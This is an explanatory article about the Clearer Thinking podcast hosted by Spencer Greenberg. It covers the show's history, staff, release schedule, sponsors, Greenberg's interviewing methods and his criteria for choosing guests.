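# The Clearer Thinking podcast: history, format and guest selection

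## How the podcast began and how it is made

*Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* is a podcast of long conversations, usually between Greenberg and a single guest, about psychology, philosophy, science, society and technology. Artificial intelligence is a regular subject. The podcast began in October 2020 and had about 330 episodes by late November 2026. Greenberg's organisation ClearerThinking.org produces the show and also publishes free tools and courses on reasoning, decisions and habits.

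Greenberg is a mathematician with a doctorate in applied mathematics from New York University. According to an older biography on Thrive Global, a wellbeing website, he specialised in machine learning and co-founded a quantitative investment firm, where he designed algorithms that made daily predictions about thousands of stocks. He later turned to psychology. His company Spark Wave runs experiments and builds products based on psychology, such as tools for mental health care. Clearer Thinking offers more than 80 interactive tools and has hundreds of thousands of users, according to its website.

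In June 2026 Greenberg published a self-help book, *The 12 Levers*, with the clinical psychologist Jeremy Stevenson. He explained in Clearer Thinking's *The Twelve Levers for a better life* (2026) that the two read more than a hundred popular self-improvement books and went through 20 kinds of therapy. They collected about 500 techniques and found that 12 broad strategies covered nearly all of them.

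### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Two overlapping communities come up often around the show. One is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members ask what an extra dollar or year of work would achieve, and they are willing to use that question to compare causes as different as malaria, factory farming and the next pandemic. The movement has its own charities, career advice and conferences. In 2025, Greenberg interviewed the economist Dean Karlan about American foreign aid for the podcast, live at one of those conferences, EA Global in New York.

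The rationalist community is a loose network, formed largely online, of people who study how to reason better, such as how to put a probability on a belief or notice when they are defending a conclusion out of pride. It has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Many rationalists are also effective altruists. The community took up AI risk early, the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction.

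Greenberg writes for both groups. He presented *The 12 Levers* in *A new rationalist self-improvement book*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where readers would recognise the term "rationalist".

### A conversation to overhear

In Clearer Thinking's *Our 100th episode!* (2022), hosted by his colleague Uri Bram, Greenberg explained why he started the show. He said his favourite kind of conversation is one in which he and a brilliant person explore ideas and build something together. He suspected that many people want conversations like that but have nobody around to have them with, and that they might like to listen in on his.

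Greenberg paid about 40 people to criticise early recordings, then released the first episodes on 14 October 2020. Some feeds, including the show's listing in one podcast database, give 13 October. Time zones probably explain this, since a directory and the official site also differ by a day for an episode in May 2026. The launch batch included the fourth episode, *Forgiveness and E-Prime* (2020), in which Greenberg talked with Josh Castle, the show's producer in its early years. They discussed the goal of the podcast, then forgiveness and E-Prime, a form of English without the verb "to be".

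The show launched with the slogan it still uses, "the podcast about ideas that matter". In the launch announcement on ClearerThinking.org, Muir (2020) explained that the phrase meant the show would favour ideas that listeners could apply right away to improve their lives and that would help them understand themselves and the world. Her sample questions included how to help a friend through a hard time, why societies collapse, and whether there are better rituals for honouring the dead. She promised a new conversation every week.

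By the 100th episode, Greenberg had broadened his definition of an idea that matters to include not only ideas people could use but also those that helped them understand how something works, even without an obvious application. He gave the example of fashion, which bores him. He would not enjoy hearing what is fashionable this month, but he would happily spend an hour on how a trend starts, and whether leading magazines pick it and others copy them or the cool kids do something random that the magazines then notice.

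The description on Clearer Thinking's home page also has the change from "and" to "or", which allows many more topics. An April 2026 episode on whether string theory is a promising theory of physics would have been hard to justify as practical advice, but it easily fits the second half of the later definition. The definition no longer excludes much, since almost any subject has a structure that somebody could explain.

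Greenberg thinks that people remember few facts from a podcast, and that nobody can record a hundred episodes without saying false things. He therefore wants the podcast to pass a test he applies to non-fiction books, which is whether people hold truer beliefs on average after reading them. He finds this more useful than asking whether a book contains any errors. Finding out whether the podcast passes would require comparing listeners' beliefs before and after listening, and Greenberg offered no such comparison.

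### Six years of episodes

The official episode pages and the podcast directories together give enough dates to work out how fast the show has moved.

| Episode | Date | Days since the row above | Average days per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 October 2020 | – | – |
| 100 | 14 April 2022 | 547 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 7 March 2024 | 693 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 11 February 2026 | 706 | 7.1 |
| 316 | 20 June 2026 | 129 | 8.1 |
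| 329 or 330 | 24 November 2026 | 157 | 11 to 12 |

The batch of episodes released at launch slightly inflates the average pace of the first hundred, but the early episodes did come out faster than weekly. The directory Play Podcasts lists 64 episodes for 2021, more than for any other year. For nearly four years after the 100th episode, the show kept almost exactly to the weekly schedule that Muir had announced.

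Episodes clearly became less frequent in the second half of 2026. Three weeks passed between the episodes of 6 and 27 October, and the next came fifteen days later, on 11 November. Two more followed on 20 and 24 November, so the longer gaps may have been temporary.

The newest episode, from 24 November, features the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier on what makes a society resilient. Its exact number is slightly uncertain. A German directory lists 330 episodes of *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg*, but in March 2026 the directory's Danish edition listed 304 when the official numbering had reached 303. If that extra entry is still in the count, Brunnermeier's episode is number 329.

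The episodes have stayed much the same length. Play Podcasts lists a median of 1 hour 18 minutes, with most episodes between 1 hour 9 minutes and 1 hour 26 minutes. By mid-May 2026 the catalogue totalled roughly 410 hours.

### Staff, editing and transcripts

A small team makes the show. In November 2026 the credits listed Greenberg as host and director, Ryan Kessler as producer and technical lead, the company WeAmplify as transcriber, and Igor Scaldini as marketing consultant. The home page also lists Kessler as audio engineer.

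The team has changed gradually. In April 2022 Castle was the producer and thanked a production team of Bram, Kessler and Janaisa Baril. In Clearer Thinking's *Spencer's takeaways after 200 episodes* (2024), Castle still introduced himself as producer. By then Kessler was the editor, WeAmplify was doing the transcripts, and Baril was no longer among those thanked. Alexandria Riley had just taken over marketing from Miles Kestran. Bram's title was "factotum", someone who does whatever needs doing.

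Castle was still appearing on the show that August, in a bonus episode with Greenberg. By autumn 2025, Clearer Thinking's credits listed Kessler as producer, so the handover happened sometime in the year or so between. Bram was no longer in the regular credits by late November 2025, but he came back in February 2026 to join Greenberg for the 300th episode. He also has a professional link to effective altruism through GiveWell, which researches charities and makes grants in global health. He once led its communications, according to Clearer Thinking's notes for that episode.

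Greenberg and his guests correct some factual errors while recording. If a guest gives a figure that Greenberg believes is wrong, he asks whether they are sure, and the two usually stop to look it up. If the guest misremembered, they record that part again, because Greenberg sees no point in broadcasting a mistake that the guest would withdraw after checking. This is a sensible way to treat listeners, but it means they may not be able to tell from a published episode how well a guest recalled the evidence or how often Greenberg caught a mistake.

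The team publishes a free, full transcript with each episode. The episode's page also lists questions that the conversation takes up, and usually includes a short biography of the guest and some links. Readers can use the transcripts to search an hour of conversation quickly and to compare Greenberg's account of his methods with what he does on the show.

The transcripts contain errors. In the transcript of the 200th episode, Greenberg tells listeners that honesty with a therapist could be the difference between "improving and improving", which cannot be what he meant. The page for Clearer Thinking's *Is patriarchy gone or hiding in plain sight?* (2026) opens with several questions about trauma, the subject of a different episode, and one of them breaks off mid-word. These errors rarely obscure the meaning, but a single odd word in a transcript is weak evidence of what someone said.

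### Money and audience

The podcast is free and carries advertising. The episode notes for November 2026 list two sponsors, both from effective altruism: 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals. 80,000 Hours sponsored Brunnermeier's episode on resilience, and Animal Charity Evaluators sponsored an episode about AI with the journalist Robert Wright, so neither paid for a conversation about its own speciality. Their funding is still relevant to judging how the show treats effective altruism. The notes for the three episodes before those list no sponsor.

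Listeners can also pay directly through a membership called Clearer Thinking Plus, announced in the notes for the 21 February 2026 episode on long COVID. Members get the podcast without advertisements, two sessions a month with a professional coach, an "advanced cognitive assessment" and seven other benefits. A second plan, called "explorer", includes everything except the coaching. Members are therefore paying for the organisation's self-improvement services at least as much as for the podcast.

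The show had some arrangement for supporters before the announcement, since Greenberg and Castle recorded Clearer Thinking's *Bonus episode for supporters!* (2024) eighteen months earlier. The show's earnings from advertisers or members are not public.

The podcast's download numbers are not public, so there are only rough signs of how many people listen. In January 2026, the Apple Podcasts page for *Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg* showed an average of 4.8 out of 5 from 133 ratings. This suggests that people who rate the show like it, but reveals very little about how many others listen. *Spencer Greenberg, PhD*, a biography from his publisher, Hachette Book Group, places the podcast in the top 1% worldwide without giving a source or naming the measure. Since many podcasts have hardly any listeners, a show could be in the top 1% with a fairly modest audience.

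In the 200th episode, Greenberg recalled an earlier survey that asked listeners which identities they claimed. "Lifelong learner" was the most common. Many listeners also identified as rationalists or effective altruists, or aspired to be, and many were self-improvement or science enthusiasts. Greenberg was pleased with the result and said it matched the audience he was aiming for. People who answer a podcast's survey tend to be its keenest followers, so rationalists and effective altruists may be less common among casual listeners than among those who replied. The team invited listeners to take a survey again in January and February 2026.

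## How Greenberg runs a conversation

According to the Clearer Thinking home page, each guest brings "four important ideas" to the show. This was probably roughly true at first. In one directory's list of Greenberg's first 25 episodes, 24 have titles that pair two topics, such as "Psychedelics and Comedy", but the conversations often covered more than that. In "Death and Story-Telling", for example, Greenberg and the writer A.J. Jacobs discussed four topics: rituals for the dead, thinking in probabilities, what people value for its own sake, and what stories do well and badly.

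By March 2022 the show was also running episodes on one subject, such as Clearer Thinking's *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good* (2022). Recent titles usually ask a single question, as in *What, if anything, will save the environment?* (2025), *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?* (2026) and *Is cash a better form of charitable aid?* (2026). Guests still bring several ideas, but these now tend to belong to one argument, whereas earlier topics such as psychedelics and comedy had little in common except the guest. The home page describes the older format.

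### From the briefing to the last question

Before recording, Greenberg tells guests that he wants a back-and-forth, as if they were sitting in a coffee shop. He also reminds them to bring concrete examples. In Clearer Thinking's 100th episode, he illustrated this with the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. He thought most people would get little from a definition but would remember the idea after hearing three good stories about it. He admitted that the right example can be hard to find and that no single example captures a whole concept.

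When a topic is new to Greenberg, he asks questions until he understands it, because he thinks many listeners need the same explanations. He says he knows a lot about psychology, mathematics and machine learning, and very little about chemistry or geography.

Greenberg stops to look up doubtful figures, which corrects simple slips if someone in the conversation notices them. Claims that nobody can look up are harder to deal with. When Uri Bram interviewed him and asked what he would do if a guest said that left-handed people are bad at maths, Greenberg said he would express surprise and ask why the guest thought so. He cares less about whether he agrees with a guest than about whether listeners hear enough of the reasoning to judge for themselves.

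After the main conversation, Josh Castle often read out a listener's question for Greenberg to answer, which could be unrelated to the episode. For example, a 2023 discussion of climate change ended with a question about which of Greenberg's projects deserved more attention. In a 2025 episode about criticisms of Greenberg, the closing question was about climate change, and he recommended cooperation between governments, better technology and pressure on large companies. He was sceptical of asking individuals to pollute less.

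### Getting past the spiel

Experts have thought about their subject for years, which makes them good guests but also hard to interview. They have many cached thoughts, meaning ideas they have gone over so often that they repeat them without thinking them through again. Greenberg calls a run of these a "spiel". He is happy to hear one for a while, since listeners need the basics, but he thinks a guest who stays in this mode isn't really talking to him. Listeners could hear the same material on other shows.

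For this reason, Greenberg dislikes episodes built around a guest's new book. He'll discuss the book, but he doesn't want the author to repeat bullet points they've probably recited 50 times on tour.

Greenberg doesn't let an important point go by. If a guest makes ten points in a row and the whole argument depends on the second, he looks for a smooth way to return to it, then tries to ask something about it that the guest hasn't heard before. In Clearer Thinking's 200th episode, he gave the example of a biologist whose research could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Asking how the biologist keeps the work safe would probably get him a list of precautions. He would rather ask how confident the biologist can be that nobody will use the research to hurt people, because then the biologist has to say whether the precautions are good enough.

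He also likes questions that change how people look at a subject. For example, most people already have an opinion on whether a country should reduce immigration, but fewer have considered how they would choose between two people who wanted to come if the country could admit only one.

Greenberg gave that example in 2024 and again in Clearer Thinking's *Our 300th episode!* (2026), so he has cached thoughts too. By the 100th episode, he was already worried about repeating himself and had started warning listeners when he might have told them something before.

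A couple of guests floundered when Greenberg questioned a premise of their usual talk. He was surprised that people could give the same talk on many podcasts without anyone asking how they knew it was true. He added that a guest without a prepared answer may still be right.

Greenberg finds this kind of challenge a little unnatural. He puts himself at about the 78th percentile for agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits, and wants people to feel good when they talk to him, but he is also very sceptical of what they tell him. He compromises by phrasing objections as questions, such as "What would you say to the argument that...?" The guest then has to address the objection without having to treat Greenberg as an opponent.

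The lesson he emphasised most after 200 episodes concerns what he calls branching points, moments when a person can say either the easy, polite thing or the more awkward thing that has just crossed their mind. One of his examples in *Some of the best ideas from our 200 Clearer Thinking Podcast episodes* (Greenberg, 2024) is a party where a woman was telling him about her belief in astrology and he caught himself nodding along. He asked her instead whether she would want to know if astrology didn't work. She said she would, and they had a much better conversation about how to test it. This led him to run a study of astrology based on sun signs.

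In his other example, a guest on the podcast described the astounding effect of a simple intervention. Greenberg's first instinct was to say "wow", but he told the guest that such a large effect made him believe the result less than a moderate one would have. This makes good statistical sense because simple interventions rarely have enormous effects, so an enormous effect is a reason to suspect an error or a lucky sample. Greenberg has seen the same pattern in therapy research, where the first trials of a new treatment often look wonderful and larger trials by researchers less committed to the treatment find a weaker effect.

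Greenberg tries to challenge a guest's claim without casting doubt on the guest's integrity or other work. This doesn't always go well. A coach he had hired told him that his worrying might come from trauma his great-grandparents had suffered, passed down by some means other than family culture. Greenberg nodded along the first couple of times, then said he didn't believe it. The coach took it badly and started citing research on worms that inherit memories. Greenberg doesn't recommend that people say everything they think, and points out that unfiltered thoughts are often boring and sometimes hurtful.

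### Why he prefers not to debate

Greenberg distinguishes his show from both interviews and debates. He sees an interviewer as someone who stays in the background and draws out the guest, whereas in a conversation the host also contributes, though the guest still gets most of the attention. In the 300th episode, Bram compared this to two people building a tower, each adding bricks, so that both end up somewhere neither could have reached alone. Greenberg agreed that this was the best kind of intellectual conversation, partly because he thinks people learn most from it and partly because he finds it fun.

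He ranks debate well below this. A good debater works out in advance what the opponent will say and how to answer it, so a debate consists mostly of cached thoughts and becomes a kind of performance. Debaters also want to win. Greenberg borrows two terms from the writer Julia Galef. People in a scout mindset want to find out what is true, while people in a soldier mindset want to defend a position. Debate encourages the soldier mindset, and an audience makes this worse by adding the fear of losing in public.

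Greenberg himself raised the objection to this view that a listener might well prefer the conclusions an expert reached after a hundred hours of thought to whatever the expert comes up with on the spot. Bram replied that such a listener should watch a lecture. Greenberg was less strict, saying that a host can also take a familiar argument deeper than usual, and that conversations in which one person mostly teaches the other can be excellent, even if they are not the highest form. His own show probably relies on such conversations, since he often talks to people who know far more about the subject than he does.

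Greenberg likes to settle definitions early, to avoid disagreements that are only about what a word means. He runs a workshop in which strangers who disagree about a topic try to find out why, and he estimates that in about a third of these conversations the two discover they had only been using a word differently. With a word like "consciousness", he usually spends the first few minutes of a conversation defining it. If the two speakers can't agree on a definition, he suggests that one of them adopt the other's or that they invent a new word.

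He is also wary of provocation. When the team was planning the show, Bram proposed a jokier, more inflammatory style, and the two recorded the tenth episode, *Education and Charity* (2020). They asked whether universities are a cult and whether people should trust GiveWell, the charity evaluator. Greenberg didn't like the result, because he wants to challenge listeners intellectually and thought Bram was overstating things to rile them up.

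The team sent GiveWell the recording and published its useful reply. The main dispute was over deworming, which means giving children cheap pills against parasitic worms. GiveWell conceded that the evidence for long-term benefits rested on relatively few studies and that nobody was sure how the benefits came about. It still recommended deworming because a treatment costs less than a dollar, so even a modest chance of raising people's incomes for decades can make it worthwhile. GiveWell had also helped fund a study of people 20 years after they were treated as children, and said the results seemed to support the case for deworming.

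GiveWell corrected three other claims. When listing its top charities, Bram and Greenberg had omitted a malaria prevention programme and a vitamin A programme. They had also said that GiveWell based its recommendations partly on better nutrition, when it based them on preventing deaths and raising incomes or consumption. Finally, Bram had wrongly thought that GiveWell ignores the benefit when a poor person spends a cash gift on something that brings no lasting income. Neither host caught these mistakes while recording, which is a good argument for sending a critical episode to the organisation it criticises. However, the corrections appear in the episode notes, so people who only listen may never see them.

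### What listeners told him

Greenberg has tried to improve his hosting by collecting criticism until it stops helping, then finding a new source. He paid about 40 people to criticise his early recordings, and in the 100th episode he said they heard "a couple" of episodes. He then recorded around eight more and invited more people to review those. In the 200th episode he remembered the first round slightly differently, saying that a group of people filled in feedback forms about the first three episodes when he released the podcast.

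Greenberg next asked guests at the end of every recording what he could have done better. This worked until guests began to say that they couldn't think of anything, which he took as a sign that he had learned what he could from them. They may also have said it out of politeness. He has pointed out that people hate to tell a therapist that the therapy isn't working, and a guest who has just had a pleasant conversation has a similar reason to hold back criticism.

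Greenberg then surveyed his listeners, and one recurring complaint was that he didn't challenge guests enough. He accepted this, blamed his agreeableness, and said in April 2022 that he had been making a concerted effort to challenge them more. Some listeners were also shocked by how much he talked, apparently far more than most podcast hosts. He believed them but was less apologetic about this, because he thinks the host and guest build the conversation together. In his favorite comment, a listener told him to treat each guest as the most interesting person in the world, with only an hour left to hear everything they had to say.

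It's hard to tell how much Greenberg changed without comparing episodes from before and after the survey. He did challenge Bram in the 300th episode. When Bram said that his ideas seemed to come from the Greek muses, Greenberg asked, "Do you really believe that, though?" He later argued that anyone could test the theory if the muses differed in any way from the subconscious mind, for instance by checking whether a muse could give Bram an idea about something he knew nothing about. But Bram is a friend and was half joking, so this was an easy challenge to make.

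Greenberg also admitted in that episode that he sometimes gets excited and forgets how long he has been talking. Bram once had an idea for a tool that would chart how long each person speaks on a podcast, which would help check whether the listeners were right.

### A three-way discussion of climate change

Clearer Thinking's *How huge a deal is climate change, really?* (February 2023) was a harder test. Its guests were Diana Ürge-Vorsatz and Misha Glouberman. Ürge-Vorsatz is a professor of environmental science and was a vice chair of a working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Glouberman is a consultant who helps people talk about difficult subjects. He had tried as a layman to find out how much harm experts expect from climate change, and the figures he found were far lower than the way people talk about it had led him to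 expect.

Greenberg began with a report by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. He read out their estimates for emissions, crop yields, food prices, and deaths from heat, floods, storms and drought. Even with seven degrees of warming by 2100, they expected crop yields to keep rising. They gave a 58% chance that heat would kill more than 1.2 million people a year, up from about 225,000, a large increase but far from the end of civilisation.

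Ürge-Vorsatz replied that these were the wrong things to measure, because the worst damage comes when one problem sets off others. She described the previous summer in Hungary, which was only about two degrees hotter than average. Drought destroyed three quarters of the maize crop while the war in Ukraine also cut grain supplies, and food prices rose by 40% as a result.

Before following up, Greenberg asked Glouberman whether he wanted to add anything. Glouberman said that the three of them had started out curious but slipped into a debate within 20 minutes, because he and Greenberg had spent a long time making points for one side and Ürge-Vorsatz had naturally answered with points for the other. Greenberg said he didn't expect the conversation to become too contentious. He let Ürge-Vorsatz respond, then mostly carried on, going back to the forecasts, although three years later he would say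 that when someone slips out of a scout mindset, fixing this should come before anything else.

He did challenge the expert, however. Ürge-Vorsatz said that three or four degrees of warming could leave 4.5 billion people living in places too hot to inhabit, and Greenberg asked whether this was consistent with the forecasts. She said it wasn't, and that forecasters rely too much on past trends. Later he asked which numbers in the climate panel's reports she found most frightening. When she mentioned sea levels and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, he said a layperson couldn't tell what these meant for human lives, and asked again for predictions about people.

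She didn't have any. Greenberg then asked whether this was a fair summary of her position: the reports look mild because nobody has measured the worst effects, which are hard to quantify and which too few people fund research into. "Absolutely," she said, and added that averages also hide how badly some places will suffer. After the recording, the team asked her for papers that model the harm to people from extreme warming, and she replied that she wished there were some.

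In the 200th episode, Greenberg looked back on the discussion and thought he had let it wander. He said that three people are harder to manage than two, and that he should have explained the goal better and kept everyone on one narrow topic until they had finished it. This is reasonable, but I think Glouberman's explanation is better.

Greenberg read out seven kinds of forecast before the expert had made her case, so she could hardly respond without sounding like a debate opponent. Letting her speak first would have helped more than narrowing the topics.

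### Answering his own critics

Greenberg himself was the subject of Clearer Thinking's *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (2025). The team had collected criticisms of him in a spreadsheet, including a few from an AI system, and Castle picked the most interesting. Greenberg had to steelman each one, or state it in its strongest form, before giving his own opinion.

Greenberg was at his best when answering a listener who complained that most of ClearerThinking.org's research skips peer review, in which other researchers check a study before a journal publishes it. He agreed that peer review blocks some bad papers and improves mediocre ones, and that his team might be missing both benefits. But he said that reviewers had rarely improved his own papers much, the process takes an enormous amount of time, and bad studies get through anyway. His team tests new tools on about 40 Americans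 and then on regular users, much as he had tested the podcast.

Greenberg conceded less when the criticism was about his fondness for inventing terms, such as "importance hacking", his name for getting a study published by making its result look more valuable or novel than it is. The criticism was that "hype" already covers this. He briefly made the best case for that view, then said he strongly disagreed because a precise word makes a problem easier to think about and discuss.

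Castle pressed him hardest about Elon Musk's hand gesture at the 2025 presidential inauguration. Greenberg had claimed that few people who saw the video without having heard about it would think of a Nazi salute, and someone bet $100 against his $10 that he was wrong. Greenberg showed the video to 25 people who said they had heard no news about Musk for two weeks. He would lose if eight or more mentioned a Nazi salute, and between four and seven did.

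Castle objected that 25 people was a small sample, and that anyone who had avoided news about Musk might also know less about history. Greenberg accepted the first point and thought the second was possible. He also said the result was only very slight evidence about what Musk had intended.

A weakness of the format is that the critics weren't there. When Greenberg summed up Ürge-Vorsatz's view of climate change, she could tell him whether he had got it right and add what he had missed. In this episode, Castle had to stand in for people he had never consulted on air, and he sometimes had nothing to add. The selection also left out the survey's complaints about Greenberg's hosting, such as that he talks too much, so listeners never heard him make the best case for them.

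## Who is invited and what they discuss

Listeners have also objected to some of Greenberg's guests. In Clearer Thinking's 200th episode, he said he had heard few complaints about the show's topics or how he handled them, but people had told him he shouldn't have invited a particular person. He didn't name anyone. The complaints made him think about what his criteria for choosing guests should be.

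Greenberg's main criterion is that a guest has ideas worth discussing, whether or not they are correct. The guest also has to be good at explaining them aloud. Greenberg won't invite someone he believes to be unethical or evil, although he is slow to conclude that about a person he doesn't know. Most beliefs that outrage people wouldn't disqualify a guest, but spreading Nazi propaganda or thinking that certain groups of people should be murdered would.

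He also won't let a guest promote an idea that he thinks does more harm than good, unless he plans to argue against it and expose its flaws. The same person could still come on the show to talk about something else.

### Whether the bar is too low

That last exception is the easiest part to criticise. Christopher Kavanagh, a psychologist who co-hosts a podcast about modern gurus, gave a good argument against it while discussing Jordan Peterson in Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026). Peterson often mixes well-supported psychology with his own speculation. Listeners who look up the psychology find that it's sound, which gives them too much confidence in the rest. Kavanagh added that most people listen for entertainment and aren't very critical.

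Greenberg agreed about Peterson. He had found Peterson's lectures on personality solid, but thought an average listener couldn't tell when the wilder material began. Neither man was discussing Greenberg's own guests, but the argument applies to any show that invites people for their good ideas and doesn't discuss their bad ones, because a listener who enjoys the episode may go on to the guest's other work without the host there to ask questions.

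In 2024, Greenberg explained why he doesn't exclude people for holding harmful beliefs. He suspects that almost everyone he knows has at least one belief that would do damage if they were king for a day, and he is almost certain he has some himself. He also thinks such beliefs are weak evidence of a person's character. He would call perhaps 1% or 2% of the population evil, whereas some people would say 40% because that many support a party they hate. He mostly uses "evil" to mean being willing to dehumanise others, or to do them terrible harm for a small personal benefit.

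This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban every guest with a harmful belief, but Greenberg could adopt a stricter rule without going that far. He could ask how central the harmful idea is to a guest's work and how likely listeners are to come across it after the episode, and turn down some guests on those grounds without deciding that any of them were evil. Castle, who was interviewing him, would rather hear what controversial people have to say, though he too would exclude those with clearly bigoted views.

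In Clearer Thinking's 100th episode, a listener asked Greenberg about his blind spots. He said two people had told him that he has a naive model of evil and underestimates how many people have bad intentions. He disagreed, saying that he predicts people's behaviour well and just doesn't call as much of it evil. For example, he wouldn't use the word for an extremist who hurts people in the sincere but false belief that it will benefit them, though he would still want someone to stop the extremist. He conceded that if this were a blind spot, he probably wouldn't know.

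This is partly a disagreement about a word, but it matters when he chooses guests. A well-meaning person with a terrible plan would pass his test of character, so he has to rely mainly on his rule about harmful ideas to screen out such guests.

Neither rule can exclude guests for wrongdoing that nobody knows about yet. *Thought-provoking episodes from 6 months of our podcast* (Muir, 2021) recommended a conversation about cryptocurrency with Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed the following year, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. The case supports Greenberg's view that a guest's character is hard to judge in advance, which is also a reason not to expect much from a rule that depends on judging it.

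### Friends, public figures and strangers

Greenberg describes three kinds of guest. Some are friends of his with interesting things to say. Others are public figures he has never met, who arrive with practised talking points. The rest are little-known people doing interesting work, who don't know him and may never have been on a podcast.

This variety affects the show's tone. Bram, who knows Greenberg as playful and an inventor of games and odd social experiments, asked why so little of this comes through. Greenberg said that banter takes two people, and that a joke doesn't work if the guest answers it seriously. He usually starts with a serious conversation because every guest can handle one.

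Greenberg got to know the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman socially, after Greenberg's mother met Kahneman at a party and invited them both to dinner. Greenberg then kept running into him at events, including a conference on AI. He says he doesn't really have heroes, but that Kahneman comes closest. Other people he would love to interview have turned him down or never replied. In 2024 he was still hoping to interview the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Steven Pinker.

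Public figures often have something to promote. Greenberg had five guests in September and October 2026, and the notes for three of their episodes link to the guest's own book. He strongly dislikes book-tour conversations, so he has probably had to work to avoid them.

### From colleagues to professors

Greenberg released ten episodes at launch. Nine had one guest each, and the other was a recording of his own appearance on another show. He released sixteen episodes between 7 January and 13 May 2026, also with one guest each.

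The table below puts each guest in one group. Colleagues are people who worked on the podcast or for one of Greenberg's companies. Effective altruists and rationalists are guests whose published biography describes them that way or lists a current job in one of those movements. Academics are guests whose biography mentions a professorship or leadership of a university centre or institute.

| | Launch batch, October 2020 | January to mid-May 2026 |
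|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 3 | 1 |
| Effective altruists and rationalists | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 0 | 7 |
| Others | 2 | 1 |
| Guests without a biography | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 16 |

Six of the nine launch guests were Greenberg's colleagues or came from the two movements. The colleagues were Castle, Bram and Jeremy Stevenson, who was doing research for Spark Wave and later co-wrote *The 12 Levers*. The other three were Sam Rosen, a rationalist with an art blog; Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills; and Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours. Biographies don't usually mention friendships, so more of the nine may have known Greenberg already. The guests without an obvious connection included the writer A.J. Jacobs and Julie Kheyfets, an executive who had won a national 100-mile trail race.

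In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *curated conversations with brilliant effective altruists*, Greenberg listed nearly 60 episodes with people "in and adjacent to" the movement, including six of the ten launch episodes. He seems to have written it around the time of the 100th episode, so the list probably covered more than half of the episodes released by then. He applied the description broadly, though, and included Kahneman, Jacobs and the economist Tyler Cowen.

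By 2026, academics were the largest group. There were more than seven, because the guests without a biography include the philosopher Kate Manne and the economist Anton Korinek, both professors. Bram was the only colleague. Some change was to be expected, since a new podcast has no reputation and its host has to start with guests who will agree to appear.

Greenberg's choice of subjects changed less. Four of the sixteen episodes in 2026 were about central concerns of effective altruism: comparing charities, choosing a career that helps the world, reducing animal suffering, and the future of American foreign aid. The guests on the last two of these were academics, so counting guests by employer underestimates how much the movement still influences the show.

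### What he learned from therapists

Psychology and self-improvement have been regular subjects from the start. Muir's guide to the early episodes sorted 25 of them by theme, and self-improvement was the largest group, with six.

Greenberg has interviewed several therapists about why people suffer and what helps. David Burns, known for his work on cognitive behavioural therapy, said he now asks patients what is good about their negative feelings before trying to reduce them. Burns sees these feelings as signs of what is right with a person. Greenberg listed this among the most valuable things he learned from the first 200 episodes.

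Pia Callesen practises metacognitive therapy, which deals with people's beliefs about their own thoughts. People may keep worrying because they believe it prevents disasters, or because they believe they can't stop. Callesen teaches them to notice a worry without engaging with it. The conversation got Greenberg thinking about how much such beliefs matter, but he thinks some worry is useful for planning ahead, and he expects the therapy's promising early results to fade, as early results often do.

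Scott Miller and Daryl Chow both talked to Greenberg about getting feedback from clients. Many therapists assume they can see whether treatment is working, but Greenberg doubts it because clients are so reluctant to complain. Castle suggested that some clients may be reluctant because they have decided the therapist will never understand them, however well they explain. If so, a feedback form would help only clients who still thought it worth filling in honestly.

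Kahneman's episode was about errors of judgment more generally. He distinguished bias from noise. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one that gives a different weight each time is noisy. The conversation also covered why people tend to look for bias and overlook noise.

Greenberg has interviewed psychologists with quite different approaches to personality. In January 2026, Colin DeYoung discussed traits such as neuroticism and how stable they are over a lifetime. Seven weeks later, Steven Hayes discussed whether averages and traits measured at a few moments can explain an individual life at all.

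### People who say they are enlightened

By March 2024, at least three guests had described themselves as enlightened or reported something similar. Greenberg starts by assuming they are telling the truth about their experience, then asks what has changed. He found that their answers differed from one another.

As Greenberg remembered it, Michael Taft no longer felt that he was a self to whom things happened, and his sense of self had become one more sensation, like the redness of an apple or wind on his neck. Daniel Ingram, a doctor, described a much wider field of attention. He once had a kidney stone while treating patients, with nobody to take over, and could keep working because the pain was only around 2% of what he was aware of.

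Jeffrey Martin had interviewed many people who claimed to be enlightened, sorted their states into "locations", and developed a course to help others reach those states. Greenberg was more doubtful about this system. Some of the locations sounded frightening to him and others rather ordinary. He recalled Martin saying that 15% or 20% of people entering his study were already in one of the locations, which made Greenberg wonder how someone could be enlightened without knowing it.

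Greenberg concluded that people use the word for several different things. Two people can look at the same apple and agree to call its colour red, but they can't both look at an inner experience, so they never know whether they use a word for it in the same way. His working definition is a permanent change in experience that someone achieves through deliberate mental practice, provided the change is profound, intense or positive enough.

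It makes sense for Greenberg to trust guests' descriptions of their inner lives, since nobody else can check them. But that trust doesn't settle claims about what enlightenment lets people do, which others can check. For example, Ingram's colleagues could have said whether he worked normally with a kidney stone, and researchers could test whether Martin's course makes people calmer.

### Doubtful studies and political opponents

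Greenberg has a professional interest in unreliable research. His team runs a project called Transparent Replications, which repeats randomly chosen studies from top psychology journals. In a 2025 episode about criticisms of him, he said the project had found many very serious problems that peer review had missed.

He has discussed the subject with guests since the early episodes. The journalist Jesse Singal talked about whether people should trust social science at all and the "file drawer" effect, in which researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. In March 2026 the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed statistical significance, a common test of whether a result would be surprising if there were no real effect. They also talked about how sceptical to be when a result seems wrong but nobody can find the mistake, and why some researchers welcome attempts to repeat their work while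 others see them as an attack.

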